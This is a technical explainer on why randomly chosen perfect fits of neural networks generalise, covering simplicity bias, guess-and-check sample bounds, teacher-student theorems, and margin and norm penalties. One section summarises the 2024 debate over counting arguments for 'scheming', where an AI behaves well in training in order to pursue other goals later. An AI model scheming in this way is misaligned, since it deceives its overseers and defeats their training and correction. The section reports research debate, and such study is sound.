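Here K(f) is the approximate complexity of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. A code can identify f using a short description of the network and the weight distribution, plus about log₂[1/P(f)] further bits, so a function without a short description must have low probability.

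This bound applies to one function at a time, so it does not imply that a random draw usually gives a simple function. Complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones and may together fill nearly all of the weight space.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested how much the bias towards simple functions matters by changing its strength. Earlier work could not do this because the bias of a ReLU network hardly depends on the size of its weights. They used a ten-layer network with the same seven Boolean inputs and tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs. They drew the weights from a Gaussian and raised its standard deviation, σ_w, from 1 to 8. This moved the network into a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and weakened the bias.

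For each target function, Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until no training mistakes remained, then measured the error on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. On simple targets, networks with σ_w = 1 made significantly fewer errors than those with σ_w = 8, but both did poorly on very complex targets. The σ_w = 1 networks usually learned functions simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks usually learned more complex ones. For comparison, the researchers drew uniformly from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training examples, and this unbiased learner did no better than chance.

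A weaker bias does so much damage because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and a random draw is about equally likely to have any complexity. The σ_w = 1 network came close to this. Since 2^(−K) equals exp(−K ln 2), the network's base measure has the same form as a uniform choice over functions with an explicit complexity penalty of strength λ = ln 2.

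If P(f) falls as 2^(−αK) with α below 1, the total probability at complexity K grows as 2^((1−α)K). With α = 0.9, raising K by 100 multiplies that total by about 1,000. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function at σ_w = 8. Even so, most functions drawn at random from that network are complex.

They also capped the complexity of the functions a learner could choose. With 100 training examples, all the learners did best when the cap equalled the target's complexity. As the cap rose further, the unbiased learner's error grew linearly, since each extra unit of complexity K doubles the number of available functions, but the error of the σ_w = 1 network hardly changed. A learner that chooses uniformly over functions can therefore learn if the family is small enough, while a network with a strong simplicity bias does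 not need the restriction.

Changing σ_w also changes where gradient descent starts and how it proceeds, so the base measure may not account for the whole difference in error. To check, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the probability of each complexity in random networks by (1 − E)^n, with E taken from the five most accurate functions at that complexity. The result matched the main trends in the complexity of the functions that trained networks found, but this does not establish that training samples from the base measure.

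Larger networks behaved similarly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their error rose with σ_w and depth, both of which push a tanh network further into the chaotic regime. When Mingard and colleagues corrupted 25 or 50 per cent of the MNIST training labels, which makes the target more complex, the networks with the stronger simplicity bias lost part of their advantage.

No base measure is better for every target. Averaged over all 2¹²⁸ Boolean targets, the two networks and the unbiased learner make the same number of errors on unseen inputs, because half of the targets disagree with any given prediction. The 2023 preprint *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* shows that for some of the 65,536 functions on four-bit inputs, P(f) in the σ_w = 1 network was far below the uniform value of 2⁻¹⁶. On those targets, the network would do worse than random guessing.

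### Networks that are not biased towards simplicity

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) dispute that neural networks have an inherent simplicity bias. In their account, each architecture has a typical level of complexity, which may be low or high. They drew random weights, evaluated each network on a regular grid of inputs and decomposed the resulting function into waves. They measured complexity by the average frequency of these waves, weighted by their coefficients. Two other measures, based on polynomials and Lempel-Ziv compression, gave closely correlated results.

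ReLU networks had low complexity at every depth and weight size tested, with almost no variation between draws. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Several other components also made a difference:

- Residual connections, the shortcuts used in ResNets, reduced complexity to some of the lowest levels for all types of unit.
- Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within a layer, removed the effect of weight size.
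- Multiplying internal signals by one another, as attention layers do, increased complexity.
- Width had no effect, which agrees with Martinetz and Martinetz's measurements of D(E).

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias towards low frequencies. Its single hidden layer has one sine unit for each frequency, with fixed input weights, so random values of the adjustable weights produce a function that looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but its predictions are practically useless.

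The white-noise network also helps to explain an earlier result by Chiang and colleagues, who reported that random networks generalise well if they fit the training data. Teney and colleagues reproduced this with a different loss function, but not when they substituted the white-noise network. They picked among good fits in the same way both times, so the failure must come from the map from weights to functions.

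A bias towards complexity can be useful if the target is complex. In another experiment, networks received lists of integers from 0 to 15 and had to classify them by their sum modulo 10, 7 or 4. The label alternates faster when the modulus is smaller. ReLU networks fit the training data in all three versions but generalised only with modulus 10.

Some networks with other units generalised in all three versions once the researchers multiplied the input to each unit by a suitable constant. Larger constants raise the typical complexity, and the best constant increased as the modulus fell. But some types of unit failed even with a tuned constant, so matching the target's complexity is not enough for a network to generalise.

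A simplicity bias can also favour the wrong rule when several rules fit the data. Teney and colleagues trained networks on images in which both a handwritten digit and a band of colour predicted the target value. Networks with low complexity before training relied on the colour, the simpler cue. Accuracy on the digits was highest for networks with intermediate complexity before training.

Two further experiments suggest that these biases come from the architecture. In an architecture biased towards simplicity, gradient descent did not find complex solutions even when it started from a complex function, so the starting point is a less likely explanation for the effect of σ_w. Untrained copies of the language model GPT-2 generated relatively simple, compressible sequences. Replacing their usual units with ReLU units made the sequences simpler, while tanh and sine units made them more complex.

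Valle Pérez and colleagues and Teney and colleagues both find a simplicity bias in ReLU networks, but their results differ on how far it extends to other networks. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from small networks, where researchers can examine the whole function.

Accurate fits can therefore fill most of the weight space only if the functions that an architecture typically produces resemble the target, so Pakman and colleagues treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. They object to volume as a basic explanation because the training set alone does not determine which perfect fits generalise. Simplicity bias is a property of the learning setup, and researchers can measure it before choosing a target. It also shortens guess and check for simple targets, because each draw is more likely to hit the target function. This probability leads to bounds on the number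 of examples needed.

### Sphere, cube or Gaussian

No uniform probability distribution covers all possible weights, because their total volume is infinite. Researchers must either limit the size of the weights or use a distribution that falls off with size, such as the Gaussian often used to initialise training.

For some networks, such as ReLU networks without bias terms, several of these options give the same distribution over functions. Rescaling a layer's weights in such a ReLU network changes no labels, so only their direction matters. A Gaussian with equal variance for all weights in a layer makes every direction equally likely, whatever the variance, and so does a uniform distribution over a sphere or a ball.

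Drawing weights uniformly from a cube does not make every direction equally likely, because a cube extends further towards its corners than towards the centres of its faces. Weights of similar size are therefore more likely, which is why each majority vote in the table has a probability of 6.3 per cent under the cube and 4.4 per cent under the sphere.

The choice of weight distribution seems to matter little in larger ReLU networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared Gaussian and cube distributions with several variances and found very small effects on the overall curve of probabilities. Teney and colleagues found similar results with Gaussian, ball and long-tailed distributions. One likely reason is that each unit in a wide layer adds up many weighted inputs, and by the central limit theorem the sum is close to Gaussian for most weight distributions with finite variance.

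Weight size matters much more for tanh units, because rescaling the weights changes the function. With the same architecture and Gaussian weights, the σ_w = 1 network produced functions of nearly every complexity, while the σ_w = 8 network produced mostly complex ones. A prediction about a tanh network's typical perfect fits therefore has to specify the size of the weights as well as the shape of their distribution.

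### The dispute over counting arguments for deceptive AI

In 2024, AI safety researchers argued over a similar question about "scheming", where an AI behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith had described a counting argument that training is more likely to produce a schemer, because a wide range of goals could lead a model to scheme, while a model that does not scheme needs fairly specific goals. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, objected that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always overfit. They cited a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples and generalised, although almost all functions that fit those examples fail on other sums. They traced the error to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability, and rejected both this argument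 and a looser version that Carlsmith preferred. In the comments on their post, Evan Hubinger and others replied that the count should cover programs or weight settings instead of functions. A simple rule leaves more bits free to vary than a memorised list of answers, so it has more implementations, and this count favours generalisation. A reply to a related essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), also points out that prominent proponents such as Hubinger do not endorse counting functions. The addition example refutes a uniform count over functions, but a count over weights could still favour either scheming or not scheming. Hubinger himself thought that researchers did not understand weight space well enough to carry out that count effectively.

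## When is a random perfect fit provably accurate?

Theorists can do part of the count over weights when they know what kind of rule produced the labels. Suppose one model, the teacher, generates the labels and another, the student, learns them. Let p be the probability that a student with randomly drawn weights computes the same function as the teacher. A random perfect fit is accurate once the number of training examples is large compared with ln(1/p), so the main task is to show that p is not too small.

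### The guess-and-check bound

The teacher's function fits every training set, so guess and check stops no later than the first draw that matches the teacher. If each draw matches with probability p, this takes 1/p draws on average. The draws do not depend on the training data, so we can imagine making them all in advance. The learner then picks from a list of about 1/p classifiers, however many functions the network can compute.

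For a fixed list of M classifiers, ln(M/δ)/ε examples are enough to eliminate every bad one with probability at least 1 − δ. Setting M = 1/p gives

n ≥ [ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)]/ε

If p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the two logarithms are 69.3 and 4.6, and the bound is about 1,480 examples. The search would take about 10³⁰ draws, but the number of examples depends on p only through its logarithm, so halving p adds only 14 examples.

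An unlucky search can take longer than 1/p draws. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a longer list. A list of τ draws misses the teacher with probability (1 − p)^τ, so ln(2/δ)/p draws keep this risk below δ/2. The other δ/2 covers the risk that a bad classifier on the list fits all the training data. The longer list adds only a term ln ln(2/δ), which raises the requirement in the example to about 1,530. The paper's final formula, [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)]/ε, is looser and gives about 1,700.

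The bound with R from Martinetz and colleagues gives the simpler formula without any correction, so the figure of 1,480 is rigorous. Error-free classifiers make up a share p of the base measure, so R is less than 1/p, and on average at most e^(−εn)/p of the perfect fits are bad.

PAC-Bayes theory bounds the average true error of classifiers drawn from a data-dependent distribution. It gives the same sample size up to a constant factor, because D(Q*‖Q) = ln(1/V) and V is at least p. Markov's inequality turns the bound on the average into a guarantee for a single draw, but this multiplies the sample size by 1/δ, whereas the guess-and-check bound only adds a multiple of ln(1/δ).

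Berchenko published the same idea in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024), with results for randomly sampled trees that compute Boolean functions. Pakman and colleagues, who include Berchenko, explain that the "naive algorithm" in that paper is equivalent to guess and check.

### Why a wide student can match a narrow teacher

Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate why redundancy matters with a learner that stores C random bits but reads them only as far as an end marker. If a function has a 100-bit description, including the marker, every string that starts with those bits produces that function. The function therefore has probability at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, even if C is a million. If the learner chose uniformly among complete descriptions with no spare bits, short descriptions would be no more likely than long ones.

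Surplus weights in a network can act like the spare bits. Buzaglo and colleagues study fully connected networks in which each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. The teacher and student have the same depth, but the teacher's layers are narrower. The units can use any activation function that maps zero to zero, such as ReLU or tanh.

A student computes the teacher's function if some of its units copy the teacher's weights and the connections from surplus units into those copies are zero. The weights leading into the surplus units can then take any value. If K weights must take particular values, p is at least Q^(−K), so ln(1/p) is at most K ln Q. With d_l units in layer l of the student and d_l* in layer l of the teacher,

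K = Σ d_l*(d_(l−1) + 1)

where the 1 counts each unit's bias.

K can be much smaller if every unit also has an adjustable scale that multiplies its weighted input, as in some forms of normalisation. Setting a surplus unit's scale and bias to zero switches it off, so its outgoing weights no longer matter either:

K = Σ (d_l* d_(l−1)* + 2d_l)

Only the teacher's widths are now multiplied together, and the student's widths enter linearly.

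Take a teacher with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 units and one output, and a student with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Let each weight have four possible values, which is two bits, and keep ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. The formulas give these sample sizes:

| Classifier | K | Examples sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Any perfect fit by the student | 1,023,001 | 28.4 million |
| Random perfect fit by the student | 11,221 | 311,000 |
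| Random perfect fit by a student with scales | 4,312 | 120,000 |
| Any perfect fit by a network of the teacher's size | 331 | 9,300 |

At 120,000 examples, the student with scales has more than eight weights per example, so the guarantee does apply to over-parameterised networks. However, wider networks need more examples. If the hidden layers had 100 units instead of 1,000, about 20,000 examples would be enough. Buzaglo and colleagues note that with an explicit preference for narrow networks, the sample size would depend only on the teacher's size.

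They prove similar results for convolutional networks, with numbers of channels instead of layer widths and an extra factor for filter size. They also calculate how small a teacher would have to be for the bound to match real error rates on ImageNet, a set of over a million labelled photographs. For a ResNet18 with two-bit weights and a true error of 0.3, the teacher could have one eighth as many channels per layer, or about 241,000 weights. For a ResNet50 with an error of 0.25, it could have one twentieth as many channels, or about 159,000 weights.

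Nobody knows whether such teachers exist. A teacher would have to label every image correctly, and Buzaglo and colleagues point out that no network has achieved this even on MNIST. Their theorem also covers only two classes, while ImageNet has 1,000. The calculation shows how small the teacher must be but does not explain why these networks generalise.

Learning from a teacher that makes some mistakes requires far more data. Buzaglo and colleagues let guess and check stop once the training error is close to the teacher's true error, so the resulting classifier may not fit the training data perfectly. The sample size then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. With p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and δ = 0.01, their formula requires about 68,000 examples to come within 0.05 of the teacher's error, compared with 1,700 for an error-free teacher.

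If the weights are continuous, a random draw usually has zero probability of matching the teacher exactly. For two-layer leaky ReLU networks, Buzaglo and colleagues assume that the training inputs keep a minimum angle from every boundary where one of the teacher's hidden units changes sign, and that the teacher's output stays away from zero. Under the first assumption, a student unit whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a teacher unit's has the same sign as that unit on all the training inputs. When they measured these gaps for Gaussian inputs, the gaps were close to the limit of numerical precision, so the bound was no better than the one for quantised weights.

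The benefit of redundancy depends on the architecture. One experiment used linear diagonal networks, simplified models that multiply several weights together for each input, on a task where only one input was relevant. Random fits matched the sparse solution more reliably when the network was deep, but two or three layers were not much better than one.

### Noisy labels and tempered overfitting

When some training labels are wrong, the teacher is no longer a perfect fit, so p no longer limits the length of the search. The length depends instead on V, the base measure of all the perfect fits. Harel and colleagues prove that V is large enough for a useful bound if the student has room to memorise the wrong labels.

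Their proof constructs a student that fits the noisy data. One group of units copies the teacher, another memorises which labels are wrong, and two further layers reverse the teacher's answer for the memorised examples. Zero scales switch off the remaining units. If a share ρ of the n labels is wrong, it takes about nH(ρ) bits to record which ones, where

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

For ρ = 0.1, H(ρ) is 0.47 bits per example. The memorising part uses about nH(ρ) one-bit weights, which is close to the minimum possible, so V is at least roughly 2^(−nH(ρ)).

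A limit on the true error follows from the survival probability (1 − E)^n. Dividing it by this lower bound on V shows that the share of perfect fits with an error of E or more is at most about

[2^H(ρ) (1 − E)]^n

This share goes to zero as n grows if E exceeds 1 − 2^(−H(ρ)), which is 0.28 for ρ = 0.1. Harel and colleagues use information theory to prove the same limit for the expected error, and it holds even if the noise depends on the input.

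The smaller value given earlier, 2ρ(1 − ρ), applies if the noise is independent of the input. In that case, a typical perfect fit disagrees with the teacher on a share ρ of new inputs. Each new label also differs from the teacher's with probability ρ, and the classifier makes an error when either its prediction or the label, but not both, differs from the teacher's.

A rough calculation suggests why the rate of disagreement is ρ. Suppose a network departs from the teacher at random on a share c of inputs. It matches a particular pattern of ρn wrong labels with probability

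c^(ρn) (1 − c)^((1−ρ)n)

which is largest at c = ρ. As n grows, networks with other rates of disagreement become much less likely to fit the data.

Mallinar and colleagues call this outcome tempered overfitting. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the best possible value, which is 0.10 for ρ = 0.1, and catastrophic if the classifier becomes no better than chance. A typical perfect fit falls in between, with an error of 0.18. More data does not remove the extra 0.08, because the new examples contain the same share of wrong labels and the classifier has to fit those too. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, also has roughly twice the best possible error when given enough data.

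Harel and colleagues prove the same limits for the perfect fit with the fewest weights, which must also fit every wrong label. Choosing the smallest network is a form of explicit regularisation, but in this setting it has no advantage over a random draw once n is large.

The theorem applies to an unusual kind of network, in which inputs are strings of d bits and all weights and unit outputs are 0 or 1. The student needs at least 16 layers, most of them wider than the teacher's by roughly n^(3/4) units, ignoring logarithmic factors. Harel and colleagues acknowledge that these sizes may be impractical.

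The sample size n must also be much larger than d² ln d, than the number of units in the student, and than the fourth power of the number of units in the teacher. The student's size matters because switching off each surplus unit reduces the lower bound on V. Even if the inputs are spread evenly, n must be much smaller than 2^(d/2) so that the same input rarely appears with two different labels. The student can still be over-parameterised within these limits, because two adjacent layers of n^(3/4) units each have n^(3/2) weights between them.

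More precise weights weaken the guarantee. With Q possible values per weight, the error limit for arbitrary noise becomes 1 − Q^(−H(ρ)). For four values and ρ = 0.1, this is 0.48, barely better than chance. The weaker limit reflects the method of proof and does not show that typical fits become less accurate.

### A threshold for zero error

The guarantee can be much stronger for regression without noise. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) proves that a random perfect fit, which matches every training target exactly, has zero true squared error once the number of training examples n passes a finite threshold.

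Let W be the number of weights in the student. The weight settings that compute the teacher's function form the teacher-equivalent set, and we can write T for its dimension. Redundant weights make T large, because they can vary without changing the function. The theorem puts the threshold at no more than

W − T + 1

Each training example imposes an equation on the weights, which with probability one lowers the dimension of the wrong fits (perfect fits outside the teacher-equivalent set) by at least one. After n examples, their dimension is at most W − n, which is below T once n reaches the threshold. Wrong fits may still exist then, but they occupy none of the perfect fits' volume, just as a curve occupies none of a surface's area.

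For instance, suppose the student computes y = uvx and the teacher is y = 2x. The teacher-equivalent set is the curve uv = 2, so W = 2, T = 1 and the threshold is at most 2. The theorem gives only an upper limit, and in this case one example with x ≠ 0 is enough.

For fully connected networks, W − T is at most K, the sum that Buzaglo and colleagues found for students without scales. The threshold is therefore at most 11,222 examples for the layer widths in the table. This is far below 311,000 because an exact target value supplies a whole equation, while a class label supplies at most one bit. For deep linear networks, whose units output a weighted sum of their inputs, the threshold is at most one more than the number of weights in the teacher, whatever the student's size.

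The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The target values contain no noise, and the student can represent the teacher exactly.
- Both functions are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. Networks with sigmoid or tanh units qualify, but ReLU networks do not.
- The inputs come from a continuous distribution.
- The draw from the set of perfect fits has a density relative to the uniform distribution on that set.

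Classification with continuous weights generally has no such threshold, because a slightly wrong classifier can label every training example correctly. For the line through a circle, the mean true error of a uniform draw keeps falling as training examples are added but never reaches zero.

Yoshida and colleagues also consider weights within a small distance t of a perfect fit. Above the threshold, a random draw of such weights has a squared error of at most (qt)² with probability 1 − O(t), where q bounds how fast the output can change with the weights. This result is closer to practice, since numerical training rarely reaches exactly zero error.

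Their first experiment used guess and check on deep linear networks with two inputs, accepting any draw with a training loss below 0.01. The theorem's limit was 22 examples, and the test losses of 1,000 draws at each sample size were consistent with it. But this is a weak test, because a linear network with two inputs and one output computes a plane at any depth. Three examples in general position determine a plane, so every exact fit is correct with far fewer than 22.

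Their second experiment used LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. Guess and check was too slow, so they trained 2,000 networks with the gradient method Adam and estimated T from another 30,000 networks trained on all the training images. They also removed about 9 per cent of the test images as ambiguous. The losses were again consistent with the estimated threshold, but networks trained by gradient descent are not random draws. A smaller experiment on the digits 0 and 1 used a random search without gradients and gave similar results.

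### How much data do the theorems require?

All these results require a student that can represent the teacher, and the guarantees for classification are useful only if ln(1/p), or ln(1/V) for noisy labels, is small compared with n. The simplicity bias that Valle Pérez and colleagues found can greatly affect the number of examples needed. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the guess-and-check bound is about 90 examples for the most common function in their Boolean network, which has a probability of about 1.1 per cent. For a function with the uniform probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, the bound is more than 900, although there are only 128 possible inputs.

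Chen and El Alaoui remark that the sample size in Harel and colleagues' theorem still amounts to a "large α regime". It scales with the fourth power of the number of teacher units, which is roughly the square of the number of teacher weights. In a linear model where the teacher and student both have d weights, the equivalent condition would be n of order d², so α = n/d would grow without limit as d increases. For a teacher with 100 units, the fourth power is 100 million, before constants or logarithmic factors.

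The guess-and-check bound requires less data, but it also fails for linear models with few examples. Suppose the teacher and student are linear classifiers with d weights of two bits each. Then p is only guaranteed to be at least 4^(−d), and the bound on the share of bad perfect fits is 4^d (1 − ε)^n. Even for ε = 0.5, this is below one only if n is greater than 2d, so when α is below 2, the bound cannot show that a typical perfect fit is better than chance.

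A deep student can have many more weights than there are examples, even when the examples greatly outnumber the teacher's weights. For instance, the 120,000 examples in the table are far fewer than the weights in a million-weight student, but there are more than 300 of them for each weight in the teacher. Chen and El Alaoui's linear classifiers have no such smaller teacher.

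## How do margin and norm penalties change the choice?

When the guess-and-check bound gives no useful guarantee, a designer can try to improve on uniform choice by making the learner prefer some perfect fits over others. The two most common preferences, for large margins and for small weights, lead to the same classifier in a linear model.

### Minimum norm and maximum margin

A linear classifier with weight vector w gives an input x the score w·x and predicts the sign of that score. Multiplying the score of a training input x_i by its label y_i = ±1 gives the training score, which is positive when the classifier is right. The margin is the smallest training score divided by the length of w:

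γ(w) = min_i y_i(w·x_i) / ‖w‖

Chatterji and Long (2021), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, define the max-margin classifier differently, as the solution of

minimise ‖w‖ subject to y_i(w·x_i) ≥ 1 for every i

The shortest weight vector w whose training scores are all at least 1 also has the largest margin. Its smallest training score is exactly 1, since otherwise a slightly shorter w would still meet the condition, so its margin is 1/‖w‖. We can rescale any other perfect fit until its smallest training score is also 1. This doesn't change its margin, which equals one divided by its new length. That length is at least ‖w‖, so the margin is at most 1/‖w‖.

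A limit on the size of the weights favours some directions over others only because of the condition on the scores. If the learner only had to get the labels right, it could meet any such limit by shrinking the weights of a perfect fit towards zero, whatever their direction.

The result also depends on the norm. Suppose the only training input is x = (1, 0.8), with label +1, and the weights must satisfy w·x ≥ 1. The Euclidean norm is smallest at w = (0.61, 0.49), which uses both coordinates. The ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, is smallest at w = (1, 0), which uses only the first. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie explain in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* that each norm has its own max-margin classifier, which maximises a different measure of distance between the boundary and the nearest training inputs.

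### Trimming and tilting an arc of perfect fits

The line through a circle shows what these preferences do to the probabilities. Let a be the width of its arc of perfect fits, with the correct angle again equally likely to lie anywhere in it. A classifier at distance x from the midpoint has a part of width a/2 + x on one side and a part of width a/2 − x on the other. The correct angle lies in each part with probability proportional to its width, and at an average distance of half that width. The mean angular error is therefore

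[(a/2 + x)² + (a/2 − x)²] / (2a) = a/4 + x²/a

At the midpoint this is a/4. For a uniform draw, the average of x² is a²/12, which gives a/3. In an arc of 36°, these are the 9° and 12° found earlier. For any other selection rule, the value is 9° plus 1/a times the mean squared distance of its choices from the midpoint.

If all inputs have length 1, a classifier's margin is the sine of its angular distance from the nearer end of the arc. Requiring a margin of at least κ therefore removes arcsin κ from each end and leaves the remaining fits equally likely. With κ = 0.156, the middle 18° remain and the mean error is 9.75°. Removing this half of the arc gives three quarters of the possible reduction in mean error. At κ = 0.309, only the midpoint qualifies.

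A soft norm penalty keeps the whole arc but changes the probabilities. Suppose the learner draws weights with density proportional to exp(−λ‖w‖²) from those with training scores of at least 1. In a direction with margin γ, the weight vector must have a length of at least 1/γ. Summing the density over all permitted lengths ℓ gives

∫ ℓ exp(−λℓ²) dℓ = exp(−λ/γ²) / (2λ), with ℓ running from 1/γ to infinity

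The preference r, relative to a uniform draw, is proportional to exp(−λ/γ²). It is largest at the midpoint and falls to zero at the ends. For λ = 0.1, the mean error is about 9.4°. As λ approaches zero, the draw becomes uniform.

The midpoint is the max-margin choice only because the inputs have equal lengths. Suppose two training inputs fix the ends of the 36° arc and one is ten times as long as the other. The longer input produces large scores even when the boundary passes close to it, so the max-margin classifier lies 3.1° from the end set by that input. If the correct angle is still equally likely to be anywhere in the arc, the mean error is 15.2°, worse than a random draw. Rescaling the inputs to the same length would return the max-margin choice to the midpoint.

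### The limit of a vanishing penalty

Designers usually minimise a loss plus a penalty, such as the total logistic loss plus λ‖w‖², rather than requiring a margin explicitly. The logistic loss of a training score s is log(1 + e^(−s)), which falls towards zero as s grows but never reaches it. Rosset and colleagues prove that, for linearly separable data, the direction of the solution approaches the max-margin direction as λ goes to zero.

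As the penalty weakens, longer weight vectors become worthwhile because they raise the training scores and reduce the loss, so the solution's length t grows without limit. Compare two directions with margins γ₁ > γ₂ at the same length. For large scores the logistic loss is close to e^(−s), so the total loss is at most about n·exp(−tγ₁) in one direction and at least about exp(−tγ₂) in the other. The direction with the larger margin has the lower loss once

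t > ln(n) / (γ₁ − γ₂)

For n = 1,000 and margins of 0.30 and 0.25, this requires a length of 138. In the direction with margin 0.30, the weight vector reaches that length only if λ is below about 10⁻¹⁸. The solution can converge at a larger λ, because this calculation is based on the worst arrangement of scores, but an ordinary penalty may leave it far from the limit.

As λ approaches zero, a random draw becomes uniform again, while minimisation can still favour a particular classifier. Minimisation outputs a single classifier, so even a tiny penalty can determine which one, but the same penalty shifts the probabilities in a random draw only in proportion to its strength.

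The theorem applies to any loss that falls fast enough for the smallest score to dominate the total. The exponential loss does, and so does the hinge loss of support vector machines, which is zero for scores above 1, but a loss of 1/s, where s is the score, falls too slowly. With an ℓ1 penalty, the limit is the ℓ1 max-margin classifier. In *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier*, Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004) show that boosting, which combines many simple classifiers, approximately follows the path of ℓ1-penalised solutions as it iterates.

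*Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the theorem to neural networks in which multiplying all the weights by t multiplies every score by a fixed power of t. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property at any depth. The margin of the best penalised solution approaches the largest margin that the architecture allows. Widening the network cannot reduce this maximum, because a wider network can reproduce a narrower one. The theorem applies to the global minimum of the penalised loss, and it does not guarantee that training a network of finite width will reach that minimum.

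One experiment trained two-layer networks on 200 examples labelled by a teacher network with 10 hidden units. It compared training with and without a penalty of strength λ = 0.0005, using the same starting weights for both. Training error reached zero within the first 50 of 20,000 steps. By the end, the penalised networks had larger margins and higher test accuracy than the unpenalised ones. Since the networks fit the training data almost from the start, the improvement came from moving to other zero-error classifiers that generalised better.

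The limit itself may not be the best choice. Rosset and colleagues ask whether a stronger penalty always predicts better than maximising the margin. They write that statistical intuition and some earlier experiments favour the stronger penalty, although margin maximisation often gives reasonable results. *Comment on "Support Vector Machines with Applications"* recommends choosing the strength case by case. In its example, one kernel setting called for the strongest penalty and another for one of the weakest. A strong penalty can leave some training errors, so the choice of strength may not be limited to classifiers that fit the training data perfectly.

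### Modular addition

When the task is to learn a table, classifiers that fit the training examples perfectly can differ extremely in how well they generalise. In modular addition, a network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and m − 1 and must output the remainder of a + b after division by m. Networks often fit the training examples perfectly while failing on the rest of the table, then generalise after much more training, a delay known as "grokking".

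In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) analyse two-layer networks that square each hidden unit's input. Early in training, the weights stay close to their random starting values, so the network behaves like a kernel method, which combines fixed features. The kernel has no information about the order of the numbers, so learning addition is as hard for it as learning any table made by shuffling the numbers. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that such a method needs a constant fraction of all possible examples for a low squared error, even though it can fit far fewer examples perfectly.

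Networks that fit the training data perfectly need fewer examples to generalise when their weights are small. In one version of the task, the network judges whether a proposed answer c is correct, so there are m³ possible examples. About m² examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if the network's largest weight is within a constant factor of the smallest value that allows a perfect fit. In another version, the network chooses among m answers, so there are m² possible examples, and networks that fit perfectly with nearly the largest possible margin need about m^(5/3), again up to logarithmic factors. For m = 101, this is about 2,190 of 10,201 pairs, ignoring constants and logarithms.

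Mohamadi and colleagues trained networks on 2m^(5/3) pairs with a penalty of strength 10⁻²⁰ on the largest weight. The networks fitted the training data, then generalised, and their largest weight did not grow with m. This supports the explanation based on norms, but the lower bound for kernels concerns squared error. A kernel method could have a high squared error and still rank the correct answer first, so the separation between networks and kernel methods remains unproved for classification error.

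Margin can also select among weight settings that all have zero true error. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) studies the same kind of network trained on the whole addition table. For a suitable norm and enough hidden units, each active unit of a max-margin network responds to a single frequency, and the network as a whole uses every frequency. Other weight settings compute the same table without this structure but have a smaller margin, so preferring a larger margin changes how the network computes its answers but not how accurate they are.

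### Guarantees for small norms and large margins

A short calculation by Liang and Recht (2021), in *Interpolating Classifiers Make Few Mistakes*, shows why a small norm limits mistakes. Their classifier is the shortest weight vector whose score equals the label, +1 or −1, on every training example. Let w_i be the solution for the first i examples, and use w_(i−1) to predict the next one. The squared prediction error is then

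(y_i − w_(i−1)·x_i)² = s_i² (‖w_i‖² − ‖w_(i−1)‖²)

where s_i is the distance from x_i to the space spanned by the earlier inputs. This distance is at most L, the length of the longest input. When we add up the errors, the intermediate norms cancel and the total is at most L²‖w_n‖². A mistake means that the score has the wrong sign or is zero, which makes the squared error at least 1, so the number of mistakes is also at most L²‖w_n‖².

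The expected value of this quantity, divided by n, bounds the average true error of the successive classifiers. It also bounds the final classifier's error if more data never increases the error. With inputs of length 1, a norm of 10 and 2,000 examples, the bound is 5 per cent. The bound requires no assumption about a teacher, but it is useful only if the norm grows slowly with n. If all the inputs are at right angles to one another and have length L, then ‖w_n‖² = n/L² and the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

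A learner can predict well without finding the exact minimum norm. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, study regression with noisy targets, a few useful inputs and very many weak, irrelevant ones. As the number of training examples grows, the minimum-norm perfect fit approaches the best possible squared error. The worst perfect fit with a norm up to c times the minimum has c² times that error, so a 10 per cent increase in the norm raises the error by at most 21 per cent. This guarantee requires a perfect fit as well as a small norm, because a norm limit loose enough to include the minimum-norm fit also includes weights that do not fit the data and whose true and training errors differ without bound.

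Large margins can also protect against wrong labels in very high dimensions. Chatterji and Long consider two classes centred at +μ and −μ, with an adversary changing up to a small share ρ of the labels. The max-margin classifier's error is at most

ρ + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/d)

where c is a constant. The second term vanishes if ‖μ‖⁴ grows faster than d. This would be benign overfitting if nothing could beat an error of ρ, as with random label flips. The typical perfect fits in Harel and colleagues' theorem approach 2ρ(1 − ρ) instead, but that theorem covers deep binary networks, so the difference need not come from the margin.

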